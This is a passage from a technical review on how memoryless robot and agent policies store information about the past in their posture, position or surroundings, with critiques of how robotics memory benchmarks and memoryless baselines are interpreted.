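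The control also departs from the definition, which calls for a noisy copy. The researchers removed the path and kept the routes, so the two conditions differed only in how the grid looked. Adding noise to the agent's movements instead could have made the task harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Removing the path was more informative, but it measured the value of seeing the path.

This doesn't change the reward totals, but it means the difference in reward between the two grids can't be due to artifacts that only one of them contains.

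### Reading without writing

The researchers acknowledge that their agents did not write the fixed paths, but argue that an agent can benefit from a record it only reads. They take this to suggest that reading is more fundamental than writing when an agent learns to navigate. They add that the criteria for external memory they took from Michaelian, one of which is that a memory can change, may need refinement.

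In these experiments, agents learned to use a path even though no reward depended on following it. But a fixed path does not record the agent's past, and it helps an agent that has just arrived as much as one that has been there before. Only the fading trail gives an agent information that its own actions produced.

Even in this experiment, the researchers describe the effect as unintentional. The environment draws a trail wherever the agent goes, whether or not the agent ever looks at it, so the experiment shows at most accidental use. Both the paper and the slides list as an open question whether agents can learn to create artifacts because they will benefit from them later.

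To test this, the researchers could use a task that depends on something seen earlier in the episode and let agents choose whether to lose a little reward by leaving a mark. As with the penalty for changing lanes in the two-lane maze, agents that had learned to write for later use should stop giving up reward to leave marks after retraining with invisible ones. Martin's question about whether an agent can adjust its own capacity when artifacts are available would need a different experiment, since every agent in this one had a fixed number of weights.

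## Evolved controllers and robot arms that use the body

An agent's position and posture result from its past actions, so they carry a trace of its past even when it leaves no visible trail. The best evidence that agents come to rely on such traces comes from simulated robots with evolved controllers. The evidence from robot arms is much more limited, although one group of researchers reported observing the effect themselves.

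### Getting by without a record

Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo (2005), in *Is an Embodied System Ever Purely Reactive?*, gave a simple simulated agent a reactive controller and two tasks that seem to require internal state: orienting itself by sight, even when its sensors were inverted, and telling objects apart. They attributed its success partly to the controller's response at each instant and partly to the agent's recent history of interaction with its surroundings. They concluded that one cannot deduce the agent's behaviour from the controller alone.

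Inverted sensors look like a problem for memory because a single glance does not reveal whether they are inverted. A made-up example shows how position can get round this. An agent slides along a track beneath a slowly falling ball and has to finish directly under it. It sees how high the ball is and on which side, but in half the episodes left and right are swapped. A memoryless policy can solve this with two rules:

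- While the ball is in the upper half of its fall, move left.
- Once it is in the lower half, move right until the ball is directly overhead, then stop.

If the first phase lasts long enough, the agent is always to the left of the ball when the second phase begins. Moving right is then correct whichever side the ball appears to be on.

The agent in this example succeeds without storing anything about the episode. It is to the left of the ball at the halfway point in every episode, so its position does not distinguish one past from another. Its early moves take it to a place where it no longer matters whether the sensors are inverted.

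In *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents*, Nolfi (2002) describes four ways reactive agents can manage without internal state. They can steer towards unambiguous sensor readings and away from ambiguous ones. They can also act so that their readings are easier to separate into groups requiring different responses. Some use readings that indirectly carry information about the environment because of how the agent behaves. Others rely on behaviour that emerges from a long interaction between the robot and its surroundings. In the third case, the indirect information can include a record of an earlier event, as the lane does in the two-lane T-maze. A memoryless agent that solves a "memory task" may therefore have stored information or made storage unnecessary, and we cannot tell which from its score alone.

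### A maze with two junctions

Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, ran an experiment that does settle the question. They simulated the marXbot, a round robot 17 cm across, in a maze with two successive junctions and four possible destinations. The first corridor had two green beacons, each on the left or the right. The first beacon's side showed which way to turn at the first junction, and the second's showed which way to turn at the second. The robot could not see either beacon when it had to turn.

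The robot had infrared sensors and a rotating scanner for detecting walls, and a camera that measured the amount of green and blue in each of four directions. In the simplest version, these 22 inputs connected directly to two motors, so the network had no memory. The robot's starting position, its heading and the lengths of the corridors varied from trial to trial, and the sensors and motors were noisy.

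A robot with no record of the beacons could reach the right destination in only a quarter of trials. The best reactive robot from ten evolutionary runs did so in 71.7% of 600 trials. Identifying one of the four destinations takes 2 bits of information. By Fano's inequality, a robot that is right 71.7% of the time must have access to at least 0.69 bits about which destination is correct.

This robot kept the information in its sideways position and heading. After two beacons on the right, it drove along the right side of the first corridor. It turned right at the junction because the right wall was nearer, came out on the right side of the second corridor and turned right again. After a beacon on the right and then one on the left, it moved right and then back to the middle. It still turned right at the first junction, but from the middle it came out on the left side of the second corridor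 and turned left there.

The robot's position at the end of the first corridor therefore determined both turns. The robot kept this information while moving, as did the mover in Zhou's target-reaching task.

Carvalho and Nolfi checked this by placing the robot at the end of the first corridor in many positions and headings. Its destination depended mainly on its distance from the centre line and less on its heading. They also trained a separate network to predict the destination from the robot's position and heading 40 cm before the first junction, and its predictions were 84% accurate.

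The robot's errors were not spread evenly across the four routes. When the correct route was left and then right, it went left twice in 46.7% of trials and right then left in 10.7%, so it succeeded in at most 43%. If all four routes were equally common, it must have averaged at least 81% on the other three. Two of its four "lanes" were evidently so close together that noise could shift the robot from one to the other.

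### Moving the robot to a different lane

In the decisive test, experimenters moved the robot during a trial to a position and heading that normally led to a different destination. Reactive robots then went to the destination that matched their new position in 98% of cases. This also rules out the possibility that they were steering by the blue cylinder that marked the correct destination. Their camera could detect blue, but following the cylinder would not have taken them to the wrong place.

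Carvalho and Nolfi also evolved robots with six internal neurons whose activity depended partly on their own previous activity. The best of these robots succeeded in 92.8% of trials, and the best with neurons that were also connected to one another succeeded in 96.3%. Both kinds could have remembered the beacons internally, but the robots without these connections behaved like the reactive robots when moved. The 98% figure covers both them and the reactive robots. Their internal neurons helped them approach the beacons from a more consistent position and keep their routes further apart, which made the record in their bodies more reliable.

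Only the robot with interconnected neurons could often recover. It returned to its original route in 60% of cases if it could move immediately, in 20% if the experimenters held it still for one second, and never if they held it for three. It therefore remembered the route internally, but only briefly, and still relied heavily on its position to keep track of the route.

The evolved robots keep their record better than the agent in the noisy two-lane T-maze, because their steering pulls them back towards the route they are on. Carvalho and Nolfi describe each route as a *basin of attraction*, a set of positions and headings from which the robot ends up at the same destination. Small disturbances leave the robot inside its basin, and later steering reduces them, as in the four-lane corridor. A memoryless robot does not correct a disturbance large enough to push it into another basin.

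### Taking the lanes away

Carvalho and Nolfi then tried to prevent the robots from using their position, first by narrowing the corridors to 29 cm. This left a robot 17 cm across only 12 cm of sideways room. In most runs, the evolved robots learned to reach just one destination and so succeeded about a quarter of the time. They seldom got stuck or hit obstacles, so they failed mainly because they chose the wrong turns, not because the tight space was hard to drive in.

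In a second series, the experimenters left the corridors at full width but moved the robots 3 to 9 cm sideways and turned them by up to 15 degrees, about three times per second on average. This remedy, which Zhou and colleagues later proposed, worked here. Reactive robots that evolved under these conditions performed very poorly, even when the experimenters tested them without the disturbances.

Robots with internal neurons also did much worse in both series, and most failed to develop an adequate internal substitute for the easy reactive solution that had been removed. Other researchers had argued that easy reactive solutions trap evolution and keep it from finding solutions that use internal memory. If so, removing the easy solution should have helped these robots.

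When the disturbances occurred in only half the trials, however, robots with interconnected neurons evolved a good internal memory. The best one recovered from most displacements even after being held still for three seconds. In that run, the robot mastered undisturbed trials first and disturbed ones later, which suggests that evolution added internal memory to a working solution that used position.

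### Why evolution found these solutions

The four-destination maze meets most of the requirements for trained storage. The robots' responses to the beacons stored the information in their positions, and moving a robot changed where it went. Fitness depended only on how close a robot finished to the correct destination, so keeping to one side of the corridor was not directly rewarded.

Carvalho and Nolfi think that evolution favoured robots that began to turn early, because moving to the right before a right turn makes the turn smoother, and that over many generations this preparation started earlier until it began at the beacons. But if smoother turning is useful in itself, robots might keep to one side even if they had no need to remember. To test this, the experimenters would have to repeat the beacons at the junctions, evolve the robots again and check whether they still chose their side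 early.

Pezzulo and Nolfi (2019), in *Making the Environment an Informative Place*, give a more general reason to expect such solutions. Their training process makes random changes to a robot and keeps those that improve its overall performance. The process does not favour internal memory over position, so it tends to settle on whichever effective solution is easiest to reach. They say that robots free to find their own solution exploit this kind of coordination in every such experiment. This is a strong generalisation from their own field, and it covers more behaviour than storage, including the tricks for avoiding ambiguity that Nolfi listed in 2002.

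None of these controllers learned by reinforcement learning in the usual sense. Evolution gives each controller one score for all its trials and never estimates the value of a single action, so it avoids the error Q-learning made in Toro Icarte's three-action task.

Random mutation can also change writing and reading together, which matters because neither helps alone. The reactive network had 44 connection weights of 8 bits each, and at the initial mutation rate of 2%, a typical offspring differed from its parent in about seven bits. The fitness measure also helped, because a robot that got the first turn right and the second wrong generally finished closer to its destination than one that failed at the first junction. Selection could therefore reward the use of one beacon before use of the other had evolved.

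A network with 44 weights and no memory can store two decisions in a robot's position well enough to be right 71.7% of the time. This result applies to reinforcement learning too, because it doesn't depend on how the weights are found. But it doesn't establish whether PPO or Q-learning would find them. The best reactive robot was the best of ten simulated runs, so even evolution may not find such a good solution reliably.

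### An arm that appeared to remember with its joints

*Learning Deep Neural Network Policies with Continuous Memory States* (Zhang, McCarthy and colleagues, 2015) is the primary report of this effect in a trained robot arm. The researchers wanted to give arm policies an internal memory, partly because they had noticed that feedforward networks, which have none, could often complete "tricky tasks that seemed to require memory", apparently by storing information in the robot's physical state. The researchers compared this to a person counting on their fingers.

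A simulated arm with seven joints had to push a plate or a bottle through a horizontal or vertical slot and place it in the right pose. The policy received 26 numbers, which were the joint angles, the positions of two points on the object and the speeds of all of these, and it set the torque at each joint. It had no camera. To angle the object correctly, the policy had to determine both what the arm was holding and which way the slot ran, and contact with the slot could provide information about the slot's orientation.

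The feedforward policy succeeded in three of the four combinations, failing only to rotate the bottle into the horizontal slot. Zhang and colleagues write that such policies can "offload" memory by using "subtly different joint angles and velocities depending on their past experience". A policy that could also read and change seven memory values succeeded in all four.

The arm could have stored information in its posture, because it could observe its joints precisely and a collision with one kind of slot would leave it in a different position from a collision with the other. But Zhang and colleagues say that a policy could also solve this task without memory by reacting to collisions. The slot stays where it is, so an arm that has lost track of the slot's orientation can bump into it again. They report no experiment in which they moved the arm into the posture that a different history would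 have produced, to see whether it then behaved as if the slot had the other orientation. Success in three combinations is compatible with storage, but it is much weaker evidence than the 98% in the maze.

Their other tasks are informative because the feedforward policy failed. In one, the arm had to put a peg into one of two holes, and the policy received the cue for the correct hole only at the first time step. The researchers locked the arm during that step because otherwise the policy could have applied a large force towards the correct hole, and the arm's motion would have carried the information to later steps. With the arm locked, the feedforward policy always chose the same hole. The write condition failed because the policy received the cue but could not change its body in response.

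In a navigation task, an agent had to travel to a designated position and then return to its starting point. The feedforward policy could not do this. Here the agent was free to move while the starting point was still in view, but the task required every route to end at the same place, so the more accurately the agent reached it, the less its position could indicate where it had started.

Zhang and colleagues trained all these policies with *guided policy search*, which combines reinforcement learning with imitation. For each starting condition, a simple teacher controller learns to do the task by trial and error, with access to the full state. A neural network that receives only the observations then learns to copy the teachers. The teachers also adapt to the network. Leaving out one correction term, each teacher tries to minimise

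expected task cost + ν × (difference between the teacher's actions and the network's)

where ν sets the weight of the second term. Suppose that two teachers pass through the same posture but then need to act differently. A memoryless network cannot copy both, so both incur a penalty. If they hold the arm at slightly different angles, the network can tell the two situations apart and the penalty shrinks. The method could therefore encourage postures that carry information, even though nobody asked for them. This would explain the observation that Zhang and colleagues made, though they did not test the explanation.

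### A critic that remembers

Zhou and colleagues thought that storage in an agent's own state might also explain a result in *R-MADDPG for Partially Observable Environments and Limited Communication* (2020), by Wang, Everett and How. In the experiment, several agents learning to cooperate had to reach a goal, in some versions at the same time, while seeing only part of the environment and sending a limited number of messages.

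Each agent learned by an *actor-critic* method. The actor is the policy that chooses actions. The critic estimates future reward, and training uses these estimates to adjust which actions the actor chooses. After training, the agent acts without the critic. Wang, Everett and How added recurrent memory to the actor, the critic or both, and compared the results with MADDPG, an existing method with no memory in either.

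When the agents could observe everything, the versions with and without memory did equally well at reaching the goal. Under partial observation and a limited message budget, performance depended on the critic's memory. Giving memory only to the actor worked about as well as MADDPG, and training was more stable when both the actor and the critic had it. The researchers suggested that the actor's memory did not help by itself because the actor learns from the critic, so a critic without memory limits what the actor can learn.

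Zhou and colleagues cite this experiment in one passage as confirming that agents with a limited message budget are unlikely to learn good policies unless both sender and receiver can remember. In another, they cite it when describing memoryless actors as sufficient if the critic has memory. Both statements can be true only if the actors had some other way to remember, or if remembering mattered less than it seemed.

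An agent here could store a message in its velocity. If it turns towards the goal when the message arrives, it could afterwards follow the rule "keep going the way you are going", and if it can observe its velocity, it needs no other record of the message. A simpler explanation is that a critic with memory can estimate more accurately which actions led to reward, so it may train a better actor even if that actor never stores anything. Eligibility traces, a form of memory that existed only during training, helped Loch and Singh's agents in much the same way. Without a test that changes an agent's position or velocity after a message, the R-MADDPG results do not favour storage over better training.

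### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Recent robot policies without memory often fail at tasks that require it, even though most can observe the arm's pose. *DRAM* (2026), a paper on memory for robot manipulation, describes the standard policy without persistent memory as receiving features of the current image, an instruction and the robot's proprioceptive state (data sensed from its own body, such as joint angles). Such a policy could use information stored in the arm's posture, if there were any.

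The policy in *DRAM* outputs a *chunk* of several actions at a time. While the robot carries out a chunk without looking again, the queued actions depend on what it saw when the chunk began, so they act as a short internal memory. A policy that bridges a gap shorter than one chunk may not have needed the robot's pose to store information.

The clearest recent comparison is *RecallFlow* (2026), in which a real seven-jointed arm learned four tasks from 120 human demonstrations each. Its policies used only colour images, from one camera on the wrist and another beside the robot. The tasks were:

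- *Remember Color*: pick up the block whose colour the robot saw before someone hid and shuffled three blocks.
- *No Repeat*: touch each of three identical cups exactly once.
- *Marked Plate*: put a cube in the plate that a person set down earlier.
- *Shell Game*: lift the cup under which a person hid a block.

The researchers tested each policy on 24 layouts per task, and the person running the robot did not know which policy was in control. The policy with memory succeeded in 82.3% of trials on average, and the same policy without memory succeeded in 18.8% (18 of 96). The memoryless policies never succeeded in No Repeat, so this one succeeded in a quarter of the trials on the other three tasks. Choosing a block at random in Remember Color would succeed a third of the time. These averages provide no evidence that the memoryless policy kept a record in the arm's position.

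The failure on No Repeat is more revealing, because a memoryless policy could in principle solve the task. If the cups stood in a row, the arm could come down to the left of the first cup, brush its top, rise on the right, do the same at the next two and stop beyond the last. It would never pass through the same position twice, so its position would always show which cups it had touched. A policy that could see the arm and the cups clearly would therefore not need to remember anything.

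A policy trained on demonstrations has no particular reason to find this solution. It learns to make the demonstrated action likely given the observation, usually by maximising

Σ log π(*aₜ* | *oₜ*), summed over all steps of all demonstrations

or a related measure of similarity, where π is the policy, *oₜ* the observation at step *t* and *aₜ* the demonstrator's action. Whether the robot completes the task does not appear in the formula. A person who remembers which cups they have touched may go back over the same position or visit the cups in any order. From the same observation, the demonstrations then lead to different cups, and the policy can only copy the mixture. Even if it chose three cups at random, it would touch three different ones in 6 of 27 cases, or 22%, and it would still not know when to stop.

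The same applies to Remember Color. A policy could move the arm left for red and right for blue, hold it there during the shuffle, and then use the arm's position to choose a block. But a demonstrator who remembers the colour doesn't need to move the arm early. If they keep it still, a policy that copies them will too, and training will treat any movement that could have recorded the colour as an error.

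### Copying a habit and learning from reward

Imitation can still pass on a record that the demonstrators leave by habit. Suppose human drivers in the two-lane T-maze remember the colour and always turn correctly. If they choose their lane without regard to colour, they leave no such record. Their demonstrations then contain equal numbers of upward and downward turns from each lane, so a memoryless policy that copies them scores 50%.

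Now suppose that the drivers take the upper lane in 80% of red episodes and the lower lane in 80% of green ones, simply because they like to get into position early. A policy that reproduces these probabilities also takes the matching lane 80% of the time. At the junction, 80% of the drivers in the upper lane turned up and 20% of those in the lower lane did. In the earlier formula, *w* and *r* are both 0.6, so the success rate is

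½ + ½ × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68

If the policy instead takes the most common action at every step, it always chooses the matching lane and then turns correctly, so it scores 100%. The policy relies entirely on its lane as a record of which way to turn, although the drivers it copies never used their lane that way. Similarly, if a demonstrator leans a robot arm towards the cup they intend to lift, a policy that copies them could learn to use the arm's position as a record of which cup to lift.

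Reinforcement learning, by contrast, would strengthen both the writing and the reading in the drivers' habit if it started from the policy that scores 68%, because any small increase in *w* or *r* raises the average reward. In the policy that copies drivers with no habit, *w* and *r* are both zero, so the habit would have to begin through exploration. That is harder for a robot arm, because its random movements must carry the cue through a long sequence of contacts and still leave the arm able to finish the task.

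The failures in *RecallFlow* are therefore good evidence about policies trained by copying demonstrations that contain no usable record, but they provide little evidence about what an arm would learn if it were rewarded for choosing the right block and could move while the colour was in view.

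## What a stateless policy can and cannot be assumed to do

Engineers often infer what an agent can do from the fact that its policy is memoryless. The reasoning goes like this:

- The policy keeps no internal state that changes during an episode.
- Its actions therefore do not depend on the past.
- The agent therefore cannot count, follow a plan over several steps or act on an earlier message.

The first statement only defines a memoryless policy. Under that definition, the past makes no further difference to the action once we know the current observation. The second statement is stronger, and it is false whenever the agent can write a record into its body or surroundings, keep it there and read it back, because the past then affects the observation and through it the action.

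The mover in Zhou's target-reaching task, for example, acts on its first token after that token has gone. A robot that has to press a wide button exactly three times can count in a similar way. It can start at the left edge, slide its finger a little to the right each time it lets go, and stop when the finger reaches the right edge. The finger's position shows how many presses the robot has made, and the number of positions the robot can tell apart limits how far it can count.

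A weaker conclusion survives. Let *E* be an earlier event, such as the colour of a light, and let *O*ₜ and *A*ₜ be the current observation and action. For any memoryless policy,

I(*E*; *A*ₜ) ≤ I(*E*; *O*ₜ)

so the action contains at most as much information about the event as the observation does. That is 0 bits at the junction of the one-cell-wide T-maze, without a clock, and 1 bit in the two-lane maze if the agent chooses its lane by colour. To prove that a stateless agent cannot act on a past event, one therefore has to examine its body and surroundings and show that it can't write the record, can't hold it or can't read it.

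Whether a policy is stateless depends on what counts as part of the policy. Zhang and colleagues point out that their arm's memory values can count as part of the policy or as part of the state, and that the calculations are the same in both cases. The same machine can therefore be described as an agent with memory or as a memoryless agent whose environment includes the memory values.

### The inference in robotics papers

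Many current robot policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Skills in Weights, Memory in Code*, write that "a Markovian [memoryless] VLA cannot reliably press multiple buttons the required numbers of times" if it has to recall those numbers from earlier observations. In their example, a robot has pressed a button once and lifted its arm. Its current view is compatible with both pressing again and stopping, so the policy "cannot choose between them".

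That is correct if the arm lifts the same way after every press, but a robot that lifted it to a different height each time could choose. Under Zhao, Ni and colleagues' more careful formal definition, a task is memory-dependent when the expert's actions depend on something the current observation doesn't reveal. A memoryless policy cannot match such an expert, but it may be able to do the task another way.

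*Memory Without Curation* (2026) says of its memory tasks that "the policy must retain a variable that the current observation no longer reveals". One such variable is the number of sugar cubes the robot has already put into a drink. Whether an observation reveals that number depends partly on what the robot does. If the robot takes the cubes from a full row in plain view, the gap in the row shows how many it has used. *DRAM* makes the safer claim that current inputs "may not reveal" information from earlier interactions.

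The assumption can also affect how researchers label tasks. In *RoboMemArena*, Lei, Song and colleagues (2026) classify a subtask as memory-dependent if its correct execution "cannot be inferred from the current observation alone" and the robot needs earlier information. They put 104 of their 151 subtasks in this class. Some involve searching drawers, and a memoryless policy may keep reopening the same drawer because the scene looks as it did before. A robot that left each searched drawer slightly open could see which ones it had yet to search, though it would have to close them all at the end if the task required that.

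*RMBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's memory complexity as the smallest number of past observations that an optimal policy must retain. It estimates this number by listing the points where "the current observation admits more than one admissible action" and counting the independent past observations needed to resolve them. The estimate can exceed the complexity as defined. In one task, a robot moves a block from a pad to the centre, presses a button and returns the block to its original pad. *RMBench* says this requires one past observation. But a memoryless policy could set the block down slightly off-centre, towards its original pad, so that the block's position later shows where to return it. If the task allows the offset and it takes no extra time, this policy is optimal and the complexity is zero by the paper's definition. If the offset takes extra time, the policy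 is not optimal, because later rewards are worth less.

Ten people who applied the written procedure agreed with the designers on an average of 96% of the labels. This is good evidence that the procedure gives consistent answers, but everyone who followed it would overlook the off-centre block.

Zhou and colleagues first infer that a channel which falls silent after a certain number of messages "requires a memory mechanism on both the sender and receiver ends". Two sections later, they give a counterexample: their mover is a receiver that works without such a mechanism. They acknowledge there that the earlier discussion assumed agents remember only through the mechanism they are given.

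### What a memoryless baseline measures

Researchers often compare a policy that has memory with a similar one that doesn't. *Remember what you did?* (2026), for example, compares its method with a memoryless counterpart that uses the same component to produce actions, and describes this as isolating memory. The comparison measures how much the method gains from internal memory, but not how much information about the past the task requires, because the memoryless policy may get some of that information from its body or surroundings. If both policies succeed, the experimenter still has to alter the cue, and anything in the body or surroundings that might record it, before concluding that the task requires no information about the past.

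In *Gated Memory Policy*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) use such a comparison to decide when a robot should consult its memory. They train one policy with access to history and one without, then label a moment "memory-required" if history makes the demonstrator's next action much easier to predict. A small network learns to predict these labels and switches the history on or off. In one of their tasks, the robot lifts a cube from one of four bins, holds it in the air for two seconds and returns it to the same bin.

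If the demonstrators always held the cube above its own bin, the arm's position would show where the cube belonged. History would improve the predictions very little, so the network would learn to leave it off. If someone then pushed the arm over a different bin, the robot would choose the wrong bin, even though the history could have corrected the mistake.

Choosing tasks on which a memoryless policy fails also removes the cases in which a memoryless robot might have used its body to remember. Zhao, Ni and colleagues used 12 of RoboMemArena's 26 tasks. They kept those on which a memoryless policy had the necessary motor skills but still failed for lack of history, and they excluded tasks that a policy could solve through "observation shortcuts". This is a sensible way to test an added memory, but the results can't be used to estimate how common it is for a memoryless robot to use its body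 to remember.

It can also be unclear why a memoryless baseline failed. *ActiveArena* (2026) describes a memoryless policy that kept handling a medium-sized block after the robot should have moved on to the small one, and attributes this to missing history. Yet a correctly placed block is a record of the finished step. If the camera showed the block, the policy failed to use that record, and better training might have been enough. If the camera had turned away, the robot needed either to remember the step or to look at the block again.

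### Resetting the network and resetting the system

Erasing a network's internal state is a good test of whether the agent uses it. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) applies this test to a robot that plays air hockey and has to keep playing when it loses track of the puck for up to half a second. The robot played much worse when the researchers erased its recurrent state at the start of a 400-millisecond blackout, so the state contained useful information.

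But erasing the state leaves the arm where it is. If the arm is already moving to meet the puck, its position and speed contain information about where the puck was going, and a policy that can observe them may continue the movement. To remove this information too, the experimenters would have to change the arm's position and speed when they erase the state. *MMLA* (2026) proposes more generally that, in systems that learn during use, each type of state should have its own reset and its own test, with the other types held constant. It presents this as a design and reports no measurements.

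Inspection has the same limitation. To find out which colour the two-lane agent saw, an inspector needs to know which lane it is in and how its weights make it respond to that lane. A log meant to explain an agent's behaviour should therefore record its body and surroundings as well as its network's activity.

### Memoryless policies inside systems that remember

A memoryless policy can also be part of a system that has ordinary memory. Zhao, Ni and colleagues built one such system, HyMeS, around π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. A separate program keeps a readable list of facts, including the plan, the current stage, where objects belong and how many times something has happened. π0.5 supplies the motor skills, and adding the program doesn't change its weights.

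The program influences the robot by steering each movement as π0.5 generates it. π0.5 starts from random noise and refines it in steps into a short sequence of actions. At each stage of the task, the program selects a score *R* that is higher for suitable movements, such as those that bring the gripper closer to the blue block. HyMeS then changes the direction of each refinement:

new direction = π0.5's direction + λ × gradient of *R*

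The gradient points towards movements with a higher score. The weight λ shrinks as the robot approaches its target, so that the learned skill controls the final contact. The system periodically checks the joint readings and recent camera images to decide when a stage is complete. It moves on when at least three of the last five checks indicate that the robot has finished.

The program raised the rate of complete success on the 12 simulated tasks from 41.3% to 60.1%. On a real robot, it raised the number of successes from 9 to 20 out of 35 trials. π0.5 has no memory, but an engineer who examined only π0.5 would be wrong to conclude that the robot can't count button presses.

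HyMeS still makes counting errors, for example when the arm shakes and presses twice or when the system fails to register a shallow press. Calls to the vision and coding models also add delay and expense. But the researchers can read the record at every step, so they can tell whether a failure came from the memory, the movement or the check. If the record were stored in the robot's posture, they would first have to work out what each posture meant.

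*Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also adds a memory layer to a frozen robot policy without further training. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), a language model directs π0.5 and keeps a working memory. Giving the language model an additional record of the robot's arm positions, gripper openings and base position while π0.5 was in control did not change how the model divided control or what it put in its working memory. A system with access to information about the body will therefore not necessarily use it.

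Language-model agents have a similar division between the model and the system around it. They have memory within a run, because the model can use earlier conversation and retrieved material while these remain in its context (*Six misconceptions about large language models*, 2026). A new run starts with a fresh context. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) says of its baseline model that "no information persists across sessions", and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that any state from an earlier call "must be specified by the user in the new prompt". The first claim holds for a model on its own, but an agent that can read files may receive information from earlier runs without the user repeating it. HyMeS is designed to work this way. Its coding agent revises the memory program after practice episodes, and later episodes start from the revised program.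 To establish that agents had devised such storage themselves, researchers would need to show that nobody had told the agents to leave the information and that later runs depended on it. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Position*, argue that models can carry information between separate interactions in their own outputs, if those outputs return as input, but this ability is not evidence that agents use it unprompted in ordinary work. A shared record also has limits, since an agent with access only to the public conversation cannot keep a word secret and also stay consistent with one fixed choice, according to *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026).

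### Messages sent by moving

Agents that work together can read each other's positions as well as their own. Zhou and colleagues describe three agents at the left ends of three lanes, with a target at the right end of one lane. Only the middle agent can see which lane has the target. The agents can see each other but cannot send messages, and every move uses fuel. The middle agent signals the target's lane with its first two moves: right then left for the top, right twice for the middle, and right then a pause for the bottom. Zhou and colleagues say that agents typically need memory to produce and interpret such sequences.

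The agents can do without memory if they use positions instead of sequences. With the cells in each lane numbered from 0, the middle agent stops at cell 1 if the target is in the top lane, at cell 2 if it is in the bottom lane, and otherwise keeps going. The top agent moves only when it sees the middle agent at cell 1, and the bottom agent moves only when it sees the middle agent at cell 2. Every rule depends only on the current observation, and the correct agent always reaches the target.

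This code causes some false starts, because the middle agent passes through cell 1 on its way to cell 2. If the three lanes are equally likely, agents that don't reach the target make an average of two moves per episode, compared with one under the two-move signals. Without any signal, all three agents would have to set off, and two would waste the whole journey.

Someone who recorded only explicit messages would find no communication here. Zhou and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check whether agents use only the messages or each other's behaviour as well. One way is to block the messages in some episodes and, in others, stop the agents from seeing each other move. If the agents still perform well without messages, their movements may be carrying the information.

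An experimenter who compares each message only with the next action can also miss part of the message's effect. In the target-reaching task, the mover's third move is always four cells, whatever tokens it received. An experimenter who looked only at that move would conclude that the tokens no longer mattered, although they determine which target the mover reaches.

### Remedies and their costs

A robot that stores information in its position may need a simpler controller, but that information is easily corrupted. Carvalho and Nolfi's robots usually went to the wrong destination when experimenters moved them, and a heavier load or a worn joint could also shift a robot into a position that encodes something else.

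Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, found a related weakness in robots that learned from demonstrations. A policy trained at a table height of 80 cm put a pen into a holder in 30 of 30 trials, but failed every time at 72 cm and at 90 cm. When the researchers shifted the arm's reported height to match the table, it again succeeded in every trial. The policy's movements depended on exact arm positions. A record of past events that depended on exact positions would fail in the same way, although this policy was not keeping such a record.

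Zhou and colleagues suggest random transitions as one remedy. These destroy fine distinctions between states, but an agent may learn to space its records further apart, as in the four-lane corridor. Zhou and colleagues also expect communication through movement to be largely robust to noise, especially when a signal lasts several steps. An agent may therefore still be able to communicate this way when noise stops it from remembering. Noise can also damage performance, as it did for Carvalho and Nolfi's reactive robots.

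Returning the body to a standard pose between the cue and the decision is more selective. It erases information stored in the robot's posture but leaves any objects the robot has moved where they are. The movement takes time, and a robot that is holding a door open may not be able to make it. The return also has to be precise, because an arm that always stops 2 mm short, on the side it came from, still stores 1 bit if the policy can detect which side that is.

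Hiding body readings from a policy makes it harder for the policy to retrieve information stored in its body, and can have other benefits. Zhao, Lu and colleagues removed joint angles and similar readings from the policy's input and had it command movements relative to the gripper's current position. Average success rose from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% when they shifted objects or arms sideways. But the policy needed a good view. In the pen task at 90 cm, it succeeded in 17 of 30 trials with one ordinary wrist camera and in 29 of 30 with two wide-angle ones.

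Those cameras also make this remedy less effective against storage. A wrist camera moves with the arm, so its picture can show where the arm is, and a wider view shows more of the scene. A milder change, adding random errors of up to 5 cm to the reported height, raised the number of successes from 0 to 24 at 72 cm and to 11 at 90 cm. These errors would make a record stored in the robot's height harder to read, but would not affect one stored in its sideways position. Zhao, Lu and colleagues were studying generalisation and did not test whether either change prevents the robot from storing information.

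An internal memory removes the need for external storage and often improves performance. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (2026), average success rose from 46.7% without stored history to 62.9% with a memory of length 6. Success was only 42.5% when the memory stored body readings instead of visual features, which suggests that the arm's earlier poses contained little information the policy could use on these tasks.

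More history can also make a policy worse. Gao and colleagues found that, on tasks that didn't require memory, a policy with 120 steps of history did significantly worse than versions with 16 steps or none. They attribute this to overfitting and unfamiliar histories, which become more likely as the input grows. The standard way to process a history also compares every step with every other, so 120 steps require about 56 times as many comparisons as 16. Chen and colleagues found that removing one of their system's memory components raised its success rate on a block-covering task from 68% to 92%, because another component already held the necessary information.

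An agent with an internal memory may still use its body to store information. Carvalho and Nolfi's robots continued to rely on position even when they had internal neurons that could have stored the route. After adding a memory, an engineer should still check where the robot keeps its information by moving it partway through the task and seeing whether it then heads for a different destination.
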